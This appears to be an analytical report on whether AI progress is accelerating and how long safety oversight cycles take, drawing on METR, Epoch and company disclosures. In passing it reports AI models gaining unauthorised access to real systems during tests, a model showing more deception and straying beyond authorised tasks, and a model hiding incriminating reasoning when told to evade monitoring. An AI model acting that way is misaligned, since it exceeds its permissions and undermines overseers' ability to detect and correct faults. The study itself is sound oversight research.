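Each additional unit of ability adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds of answering a given question correctly. This gives the unit a definite meaning, but equal gains in log-odds may not correspond to equal gains in what a model can do in the world.

Three of the four measures had sped up compared with a single straight trend from 2023 onwards. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted performance best. Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer, and developers train them heavily by reinforcement learning. They showed a one-off rise in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The result held when Epoch interpolated between releases, so more frequent launches don't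 explain it.

The steeper slope matters more for safety plans than the one-off rise that looks like a jump, because the slope continues to shorten the time available. Epoch could not establish what the slope will do next, because several continuously accelerating curves predicted individual measures almost as well as the pair of straight lines. The two lines would mean that progress moved to a faster pace and stayed there, while the curves would mean that the pace keeps rising.

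### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR looked for more recent acceleration inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR's researchers to review internal data and interview staff while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark results, training computation, staff numbers and AI usage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

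The main public evidence for METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR calculated that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers statistical noise but not the analysts' choices. When METR varied those choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The index can also change from one launch to the next. Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8, down from 25, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that the scores of earlier models shifted slightly as a result.

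When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make the rise since then look bigger than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress, so the higher figure could be correct. The public data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

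Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change in pace. Mowshowitz thinks data from unreleased internal models rule this out, and including those data raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. An outsider with only the public record could therefore mistake a faster pace for a one-off jump and expect the old pace to return.

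METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

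Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted information that it says could help competitors. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The redacted evidence may well strengthen the case, but outsiders can't tell by how much, so it would be a mistake to treat the AECI figure as METR's whole argument or the redacted evidence as proof.

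#### What the assessment implies for Anthropic's threshold

An estimate of 1.9 is close to the doubling that defines Anthropic's threshold. In August the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

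Anthropic has to compare progress both with its fastest earlier pace and with the pace it would expect without much help from AI. Suppose progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the additional 0.9. Without AI, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, so the actual pace is about 1.6 times the pace without AI. On this simple arithmetic, progress falls slightly short on the first comparison and well short on the second. If the true speed-up is 2.8, the top of METR's interval, progress is fast enough on both.

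The policy's allowance for an expected doubling could matter because measurement is slow. If the company waited another year for a tighter estimate and progress continued at the present rate, its models would advance about as much in that year as they used to in two.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Benchmarks and time horizons test finished models. In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of an earlier stage, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly they predict text they have not seen, and use it to inform shared safety standards. For a text of $N$ tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, the logarithm of perplexity is

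$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p_n$$

where $p_n$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, those scores mean that the models gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%.

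In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published record, which covers 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's latest internal model out of the fit.

Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. Under these laws, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by a fixed fraction each time computation is multiplied by a fixed factor. If computation grows exponentially at a steady rate, the loss therefore falls by less each year. For the line to steepen sevenfold, OpenAI must have increased computation much faster, found much more efficient methods, or both.

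The sevenfold figure could mislead because the earlier trend it is compared with is nearly flat. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time, but almost entirely through later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out a year or less apart, the loss had fallen by about 0.08. The 2026 pace is at most about twice as fast as that.

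The measurements are also in doubt. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published scores may not correct for it. The newer method generally packs more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. An uncorrected change would hide some progress in the early years and make the later acceleration look greater than it was, but it wouldn't create a bend in February 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

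Loss has a precise unit, but it has a severe form of the problem Lewis describes. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's models would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the recent rate, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, says nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A regulator tracking loss could see that something is speeding up, but not which dangerous skill is about to arrive.

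### Other explanations for the acceleration

Progress may have sped up only temporarily, because developers switched to a new method. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January revision, argues this. It estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards, as companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning from a small share of their computation. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share, companies can expand it only as fast as their total computation, so the post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly attributes some of the recent speed-up to progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than to greater research effort.

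This explanation fits Epoch's results well, but those of late 2026 less well. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still growth of about tenfold a year, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures by November. METR's baseline for Anthropic runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it already includes the first year of reasoning models. Because chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, the bend in OpenAI's pretraining record must have another cause, which could also be a one-off improvement. But if new methods keep arriving as the gains from old ones fade, testers face the same fast pace as if one method had kept working.

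Another possibility is that AI progress has accelerated only on tasks that suit its training. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and the three measures that sped up in Epoch's test consist mainly of programming and mathematics. WeirdML, the one measure that showed no acceleration, gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained for. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

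METR's newer tests support this reading more directly. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with figures from companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons that analysts infer from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for real tasks inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed constant, real work would improve as fast as the benchmark but about 18 months behind it, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at 3.6 months each. Naam argues that the gap is also widening, because OpenAI's internal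 horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply. If that continues, general usefulness is growing more slowly than the headline doubling time implies. However, four months is a short record, and METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, at different absolute levels.

Acceleration limited to a few skills is only somewhat reassuring for a safety plan. Programming is central to both automated AI R&D and hacking, so AI could improve at these too quickly for safety work to keep up, even while its average ability across all human work rises slowly. Meanwhile, designing evaluations is part of the oversight cycle, and METR's results suggest that it has been among the skills that have improved more slowly.

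Finally, the baseline may have been unusually slow. This is clearest for pretraining loss, because the comparison years include a long period when OpenAI improved its models by other means. It may also be true of Anthropic, whose speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR adds other developers' models. A slow baseline would matter for Anthropic's threshold, but much less to the people testing the models, because the present pace is the same whatever came before it. The exception is a company that has been catching up with its rivals, because its pace should fall once it reaches their level. That slowdown would appear first in its unreleased models.

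## Measuring how long an oversight cycle takes

A doubling time of 3.6 months leaves ample time for safety work if an oversight cycle takes a week, but very little if it takes half a year. Companies and outside reviewers publish dates for parts of the cycle, such as the cutoff for a risk report's evidence or the release of a review, but seldom for the whole cycle. Working out the total from these dates requires knowing which parts overlap.

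### The stages and their order

The work falls into eight stages:

1. Eliciting capabilities: testers look for the prompts, tools and number of attempts that bring out the best a model can do.
2. Running tests: they measure what the model can do and how it behaves.
3. Investigating surprises: they work out whether an odd result comes from a real fault, a broken test or chance.
4. Finding causes: developers trace a real fault to its origin, for example a reward in training that the model learned to exploit.
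5. Correcting: they retrain the model or change the safeguards around it.
6. Re-testing: testers check that the fault has gone and that the correction has not introduced new ones.
7. Outside review: independent evaluators examine the company's evidence and reasoning.
8. Deciding: managers, and sometimes governments, choose whether to release the model, restrict it or stop.

Tests are the easiest part to run in parallel. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes comparing GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, with an earlier model on more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks. A company with enough computers can run thousands of such tasks at once. Testers have to do some elicitation first, because a test of a badly prompted model mostly measures the prompting.

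After the tests, most stages have to wait for the previous one, since nobody can investigate a result before it exists or confidently correct a fault without knowing its cause. Outside reviewers can work in parallel with these stages if the company shares drafts and data early.

A rough formula for the average length of the cycle, leaving out outside review, is

$$T = t_{\text{elicit}} + t_{\text{longest test}} + t_{\text{investigate}} + \frac{t_{\text{cause}} + t_{\text{correct}} + t_{\text{re-test}}}{1-q} + t_{\text{decide}}$$

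Here $q$ is the chance that a correction fails its re-test and developers have to look for the cause again. If that chance is the same every time, they need $1/(1-q)$ rounds on average.

Suppose elicitation takes two weeks, the longest test takes three, and investigation and the decision take one each. Suppose also that each round of diagnosis, correction and re-testing takes five weeks, and that one correction in three fails and requires another round. The cycle then averages 14.5 weeks. Halving the longest test saves a week and a half, about a tenth of the total, and so does halving the failure rate to one in six. Outside review adds no time if it finishes while other work is still going on, but adds its full length if it starts only afterwards. AI tools may shorten several of these stages, but speeding up a test doesn't shorten the cycle unless that test is holding up the next step.

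### Starting the clock at internal use

Some models are never released publicly. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), describes one that Anthropic calls Model 2 and intends to use only internally. Model 2 scored 62.8% on the company's test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. On AECI, the broader index, it was only about a month's progress ahead. If the oversight clock started at public release, it would never start for Model 2, even though that model scored higher than Mythos 5 at the work that produces the next generation of models.

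A faulty model used inside an AI company could also affect the next model before the public has used the current one. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems used extensively inside AI companies could manipulate how developers train successor models and the evidence developers use to judge whether those models are safe.

OpenAI has added a "blocking" alignment evaluation that must be complete before staff can start using a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists a review process before internal deployment. Checks like these let testers finish the early stages of an oversight cycle before anyone relies on the model, but they can't find faults that appear only in prolonged use.

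Testing can expose the outside world to a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The models were running without cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their abilities, and a misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet. For a model tested under such conditions, measurement of the oversight cycle should start when the test starts.

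Companies don't usually announce when staff first use a model, so most published figures for the length of an oversight cycle leave out its beginning. Even Anthropic's rule for internal models starts later, giving the company 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that a model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. Staff may have used the model for weeks before that.

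### How long developers test, and how often

The time allowed for testing before release has varied widely. The Financial Times (2025), in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers of o3 had less than a week in 2025. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. Testers can now learn more in a week because they have better tools and know more about what to look for, but a week still leaves little time to follow up a surprising result.

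Evaluators can also examine models already in use, without waiting for a launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its four-week assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March.

How often a company repeats its tests depends on its safety framework. Anthropic's original interval was three months. In a history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it finished one round of evaluations under that interval three days late and used the extra time to improve elicitation. Even so, some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic moved to the six-month interval in 2024, when models were much weaker and it was easier to write tests that could challenge them. The three to six months in its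 current policy is the time between full risk reports, not between rounds of tests.

Other developers tied their early intervals to effective compute. OpenAI's original 2023 Preparedness Framework called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for evaluations with every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run. If effective compute grows 11-fold a year, it doubles in about three and a half months and rises sixfold in about nine. When progress speeds up, a compute interval takes less calendar time, so testers have to work faster, while a calendar interval gives them the same time but lets the model change more between tests.

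Assessment can also continue after a release. Six days after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results. OpenAI clarified which alignment evaluations it had built after training, and added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

### Noticing and investigating faults

An investigation can't begin until somebody notices a problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in the August risk report. The fault was in the company's own protections, so even a perfect test of the model would have missed it.

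The evaluation incidents, by contrast, went unnoticed because nobody had looked closely enough at the records Anthropic already had of what the models had done. Mowshowitz reports that Claude had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that Anthropic discovered the three break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review.

Once a company knows about a fault, the investigation can still take more than a month. Anthropic reported its three incidents on 30 July 2026. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the institute had deliberately given it access for a test. On 31 August, 32 days after its own disclosure, Anthropic was still analysing both cases in depth.

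A company can make development wait for this work, as OpenAI did when it paused its largest planned training run. According to a letter published by the office of US Representative Casar, OpenAI also quarantined the research model at the centre of its own incident and published a full technical report on 26 August. If development is paused, a slow investigation delays the next model, but if development continues, the findings just go out of date.

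Investigations may also get harder. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that investigators read to learn why a model acted as it did. OpenAI based its concern largely on tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. Astra also broke security and safety restrictions less often overall. But if written reasoning becomes less revealing, investigators will need other ways to establish a cause, and those may take longer.

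### A correction interval at OpenAI

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after the Reuters report.

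The time OpenAI needed to correct the fault may differ from the seven weeks between these dates. Testers must have found the problem before 28 September, and work on a correction could have begun before then too. GPT-6.2 may be a repaired version of GPT-6.1, or it may be a separate model that was already in training, in which case the interval mostly reflects OpenAI's release schedule. GPT-6.2 may also still have the fault and have only learned to hide it.

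The case shows that poor alignment results can stop a launch at a leading company, and that a company can have another model ready within two months. The seven-week interval is only a rough indication of how long diagnosis, correction and re-testing take, because some of that work may fall outside it and some of the interval may have been spent on other things.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

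Outside review is the best-documented part of the cycle because both the company and the reviewer date their work. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers its models as of 15 July and was published 30 days later, the longest gap the policy allows. Mowshowitz remarked that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 15 July |
|---|---|---|
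| 15 July | Coverage date of the risk report | 0 |
| 12 August | METR staff begin work at Anthropic | 28 |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the risk report | 30 |
| 20 October | METR publishes its review of the section on misalignment | 97 |
| 29 October | METR staff finish work at Anthropic | 106 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the section on automated R&D | 113 |
| 10 November | Anthropic announces in a filing that it has met its automated R&D threshold | 118 |

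In its November review, METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If they had, the public got an independent warning 113 days later, during a period in which Anthropic, by METR's estimate, was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before. The longest wait Amodei has suggested before a much stronger model helps build the next one is perhaps 90 days, which would have ended before the review appeared.

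By then Anthropic had moved on to newer models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated 9 November, four days after METR's review. In the card, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, in an amendment to its share prospectus, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic thus based its decision on a forecast and did not wait for a model that clearly qualified. A forecast can shorten the decision stage in this way, but people still need time to find and correct the faults of whichever model arrives.

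The 113 days cover only part of an oversight cycle. The public models in the report were already in use before 15 July, and the interval ends with a verdict on the evidence, before any resulting correction or re-test. But the figure overstates how long a review has to take, because METR conducted this one as part of its much larger assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, and handling the company's redactions also takes time.

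A narrower review was not much quicker, however. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. METR published it 97 days after the coverage date. The delay may have come from staffing, the date METR received the document or the checks before publication, but not from redactions, because Anthropic made none.

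Anthropic's policy sets a faster target of 30 days for external reviewers to comment publicly after receiving a report. If they received it on publication day, their comments would appear no more than 60 days after the coverage date. The policy did not strictly require an outside review of the August report. It requires one when a report covers models that have crossed the automated R&D threshold and redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, requests one.

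#### Earlier reviews

Reviewers have worked faster when companies involved them early. For a pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) stopped collecting evidence on 20 August and finalised the text on 26 October, 67 days later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed only two days later because Anthropic had shared drafts, although the evidence was more than two months old by then.

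A review of a single model took about a month. METR assessed the 11 February 2026 version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic supplied a revised version on 3 March, and METR (2026) published its review of both on 12 March, 29 days after the date of the first version.

The review of Anthropic's broader risk report of February 2026 took longer to appear. METR published a critical review of the report's section on automated R&D on 8 May, at least 69 days after the report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that this argument rested on a survey of 16 staff because the model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests.

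METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the survey and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

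A quicker review would have found the same flaws in the survey but would have had less evidence from actual use to settle the question. Some of that evidence came from months in which many people used the model and nobody reported the feared result, so more reviewers or faster analysis could not have supplied all of it. The review also started another, smaller cycle, in which Anthropic planned revisions and METR wrote a second version of its review to account for them.

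### Decisions inside companies and in government

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, make the final decision on a risk report and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When the company uses its formal outside review, reviewers receive the report within a week of that submission, so the two executives may have decided before the review is finished. This saves time but limits the reviewers' influence. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing the review before the board and the trust consider the report, and may later require this. With the current 30-day target, finishing the review first would add about a month to the process and give the board independent evidence.

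Governments usually take much longer when they need new powers. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. From proposal to enforcement took five years and three months, about 17 times as long as the 113 days in the Anthropic case. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, so those rules took less time than the Act as a whole.

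A legislature doesn't have to pass a law for each new model, so these years count toward an oversight cycle only when it uncovers a problem that no existing authority can deal with. Without new legislation, officials may depend on a company's cooperation. In a letter following up on earlier questions about the evaluation incidents, Casar's office complains that Anthropic was unwilling to provide information that members of Congress had requested.

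The durations in the table begin and end at different events, and several overlap, so adding them up would not give the length of a cycle.

| Stage | Observed duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting capabilities | No separate public figure | None |
| Running tests | Six months for GPT-4; under a week for some testers of o3; four weeks for an assessment across four companies | Financial Times; METR |
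| Noticing and closing a gap in safeguards | Eleven months | The Next Web |
| Investigating surprises | At least 32 days after disclosure | Anthropic |
| Finding causes | No separate public figure | None |
| Correcting | No separate public figure; about seven weeks from the reported shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra | Reuters for the shelving |
| Re-testing | No separate public figure | None |
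| Outside review, from the date of the report | 29 days for Opus 4.6; at least 69 days for the February 2026 risk report | METR; METR |
| Outside review, from the end of the evidence | 69 days for the 2025 pilot; 97 and 113 days for the August 2026 risk report | METR; Jurkovic and colleagues; METR |
| Decision by management | No separate public figure | None |
| New government powers | Five years and three months from proposal to enforcement | EU AI Act |

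## Calculating how much capability grows during one cycle

The doubling time of a capability measure and the length of an oversight cycle together give the growth per cycle. If a cycle takes $L$ days and the measure doubles every $D$ days, the cycle contains $L/D$ doublings, and the measure grows by a factor of

$$G = 2^{L/D}$$

The table applies this to three doubling times for time horizons: METR's first estimate of 213 days (seven months), its latest estimate of 110 days (3.6 months), and a hypothetical 30 days. The cycle lengths include the 90-day wait Amodei suggested and the 113 days that passed before METR's November review.

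| Length of cycle | Doubling every 213 days | Doubling every 110 days | Doubling every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 90 days | 1.3 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 113 days | 1.4 | 2.0 | 14 |
| 180 days | 1.8 | 3.1 | 64 |

The faster progress is, the more a delay widens the gap between the tested model and the newest one. If an outside review takes 30 days longer than planned, the newest model's capability grows by another 10% relative to the tested model's at the slowest pace in the table, 21% at the middle pace and 100% at the fastest. Doubling the pace squares the growth factor per cycle, because twice as many doublings fit into the same number of days.

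Solving the formula for cycle length gives the longest cycle that keeps growth within a chosen factor, $L = D \log_2 G$. Suppose evaluators coped well at the old doubling time, when capability grew by a factor of 1.3 over a 90-day cycle. To keep growth at that factor, they would need a cycle of about 46 days now, and of 13 days if the doubling time fell to 30 days. Whether 1.3 is the right target depends on how well their tests carry over from one model to the next.

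Growth per cycle also depends on the measure. Time horizons grow by a multiple, while a capability index such as the ECI rises by a number of points, so doubling the pace only doubles the points gained per cycle. A figure for growth per cycle means little unless the company reporting it names the measure.

### When each doubling is shorter than the last

The formula uses a constant doubling time. If AI does a growing share of AI research, the doubling time may shrink during the cycle, and estimating how fast it shrinks requires a model of this feedback.

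Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* starts from a standard equation for how research produces ideas:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the level of AI software, meaning how much a given amount of computation achieves, $E$ is research effort and $\theta$ is a constant. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software supplies proportionally more effort, so $E = cA$. Substituting this gives the growth model that Google DeepMind's researchers also use

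$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

Better software therefore speeds up the next improvement by adding research effort (through $\lambda$) and slows it down by using up the easier ideas (through $\beta$). The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, which economists call the returns to research, is roughly the number of times software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. If $r$ is below 1, so is $\gamma$, and a team with a fixed oversight cycle sees less growth in each cycle than in the one before. If both equal 1, the table above applies unchanged. If both are above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

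For $\gamma$ above 1, the time that software takes to go from any level $A$ to $2A$ is

$$\int_A^{2A} \frac{dx}{kx^{\gamma}} = \frac{1 - 2^{-(\gamma-1)}}{k(\gamma-1)}\, A^{-(\gamma-1)}$$

The next doubling starts from $2A$ instead of $A$. Only the last factor changes, so the next doubling takes $2^{-(\gamma-1)}$ times as long as this one. The doubling times form a geometric series, and if the first is $D_1$, all of them together take

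$$\frac{D_1}{1 - 2^{-(\gamma-1)}}$$

Take an illustrative $\gamma$ of 1.3 and a first doubling of 110 days. Each doubling then takes about 81% as long as the one before, which gives 110, 89, 73, 59, 48 and 39 days, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into about 586 days. The curve has no jump at any point before that date, but a team that keeps to a 90-day cycle faces this:

| Cycle | Days | Growth in $A$ during the cycle |
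|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 90 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 90 to 180 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 180 to 270 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 270 to 360 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 360 to 450 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 450 to 540 | 37 |
| 7 | 540 to 630 | The equation breaks down on day 586 |

For most of the first year, the change from one cycle to the next looks manageable, and a team relying on its experience of earlier cycles would have little warning of the sixth. With a 90-day cycle, growth per cycle first reaches a factor of 8 in the cycle that begins around day 392. With a 9-day cycle, it does so in the cycle that begins around day 567. Making oversight ten times as fast therefore delays that point by less than six months, because growth eventually becomes too fast for any cycle of fixed length. To hold growth per cycle at the initial factor of 1.7, the team would have to make each cycle about 15% shorter than the one before, going from 90 days to 76, 64 and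 then 55.

These figures are very sensitive to $\gamma$. With the same first doubling, the equation breaks down after about a year if $\gamma$ is 1.5, four and a half years if it is 1.1, and almost nine years if it is 1.05. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, likewise points out that slight changes in the assumed acceleration greatly shift the forecast dates for superintelligence.

Real software can't improve without limit, so the equation is useful for the next several doublings but not near day 586. The supply of chips and electricity and the time training runs take would slow progress before then.

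$A$ is also not the same quantity as a time horizon, although the example borrows its first doubling from METR's horizons. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines $A$ by how little computation a developer needs to train a model to a given level. The computation needed to reach GPT-2's level fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. Other estimates cited in the paper range from 1.5-fold a year for small-scale pretraining to tenfold a year for all stages of training, which happens to be a doubling every 110 days. The paper's figures also imply that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI, but nobody has a comparably firm conversion from efficiency to time horizons.

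### Estimates of the returns to software research

The best data on $r$ come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test every proposed change, so Epoch AI could use the number of tests to measure research effort. Epoch AI converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. The resulting $r$ of 0.83 is only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1.

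In four other fields, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the researchers who published. Each estimate rests on a single data point, so the medians above 1 in these fields are weak evidence. Two of the four also measure how efficiently systems train or learn from data, while the threshold strictly applies to how efficiently they run. Estimates for the US economy as a whole are about 0.25 to 0.32, so software research seems to give unusually good returns. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find that estimates for language models also range from below 1 to above it, and that the measures of both effort and progress are poor.

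How much judgement goes into such a number is clear from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It begins with Epoch AI's figure for computer vision and adjusts it five times to reach an estimate for fully automated AI research:

| Consideration | Estimate of $r$ after including it |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
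| Developers improve models after the main training run too | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines for which to devise new methods | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Several of these steps change the estimate by more than the gap between the final figure and the threshold. Forethought therefore uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and estimates about a 60% chance that progress initially accelerates.

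Forethought's median assumptions also give a much gentler curve than the example above. They account for research needing experiments as well as thought, and imply a $\gamma$ of about 1.05, so each doubling takes only 3% less time than the last. Forethought further assumes that $r$ declines steadily as software nears its ceiling, so a starting value of 1.2 falls below 1 about a sixth of the way there. A $\gamma$ of 1.3 is near the fast end of Forethought's range. It would require, for example, an $r$ of 2 and the highest value Forethought considers for the benefit of adding researchers in parallel.

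Even smooth progress can leave testers far behind if it is already fast at the start. Forethought's median guess is that full automation would at first make software progress eight times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress, as Forethought assumes, overall progress would be four times as fast even with no growth in computation, and a 90-day oversight cycle would cover about a year of progress at the old pace. Forethought estimates a chance of about 40% that three or more years of progress would happen within four months, which is barely longer than METR's 113 days. These forecasts explicitly assume that nobody pauses to understand new systems or check their safety, so they describe how far development could get ahead of oversight that cannot stop it.

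### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Both of those models begin after AI has taken over the research. Cunningham and colleagues consider the feedback while people still do part of the work. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the extra research effort that each gain in capability provides, and the capability that each gain in software efficiency provides. If the product is above 1, so is $\gamma$, and progress accelerates even with no growth in human staff or training computation.

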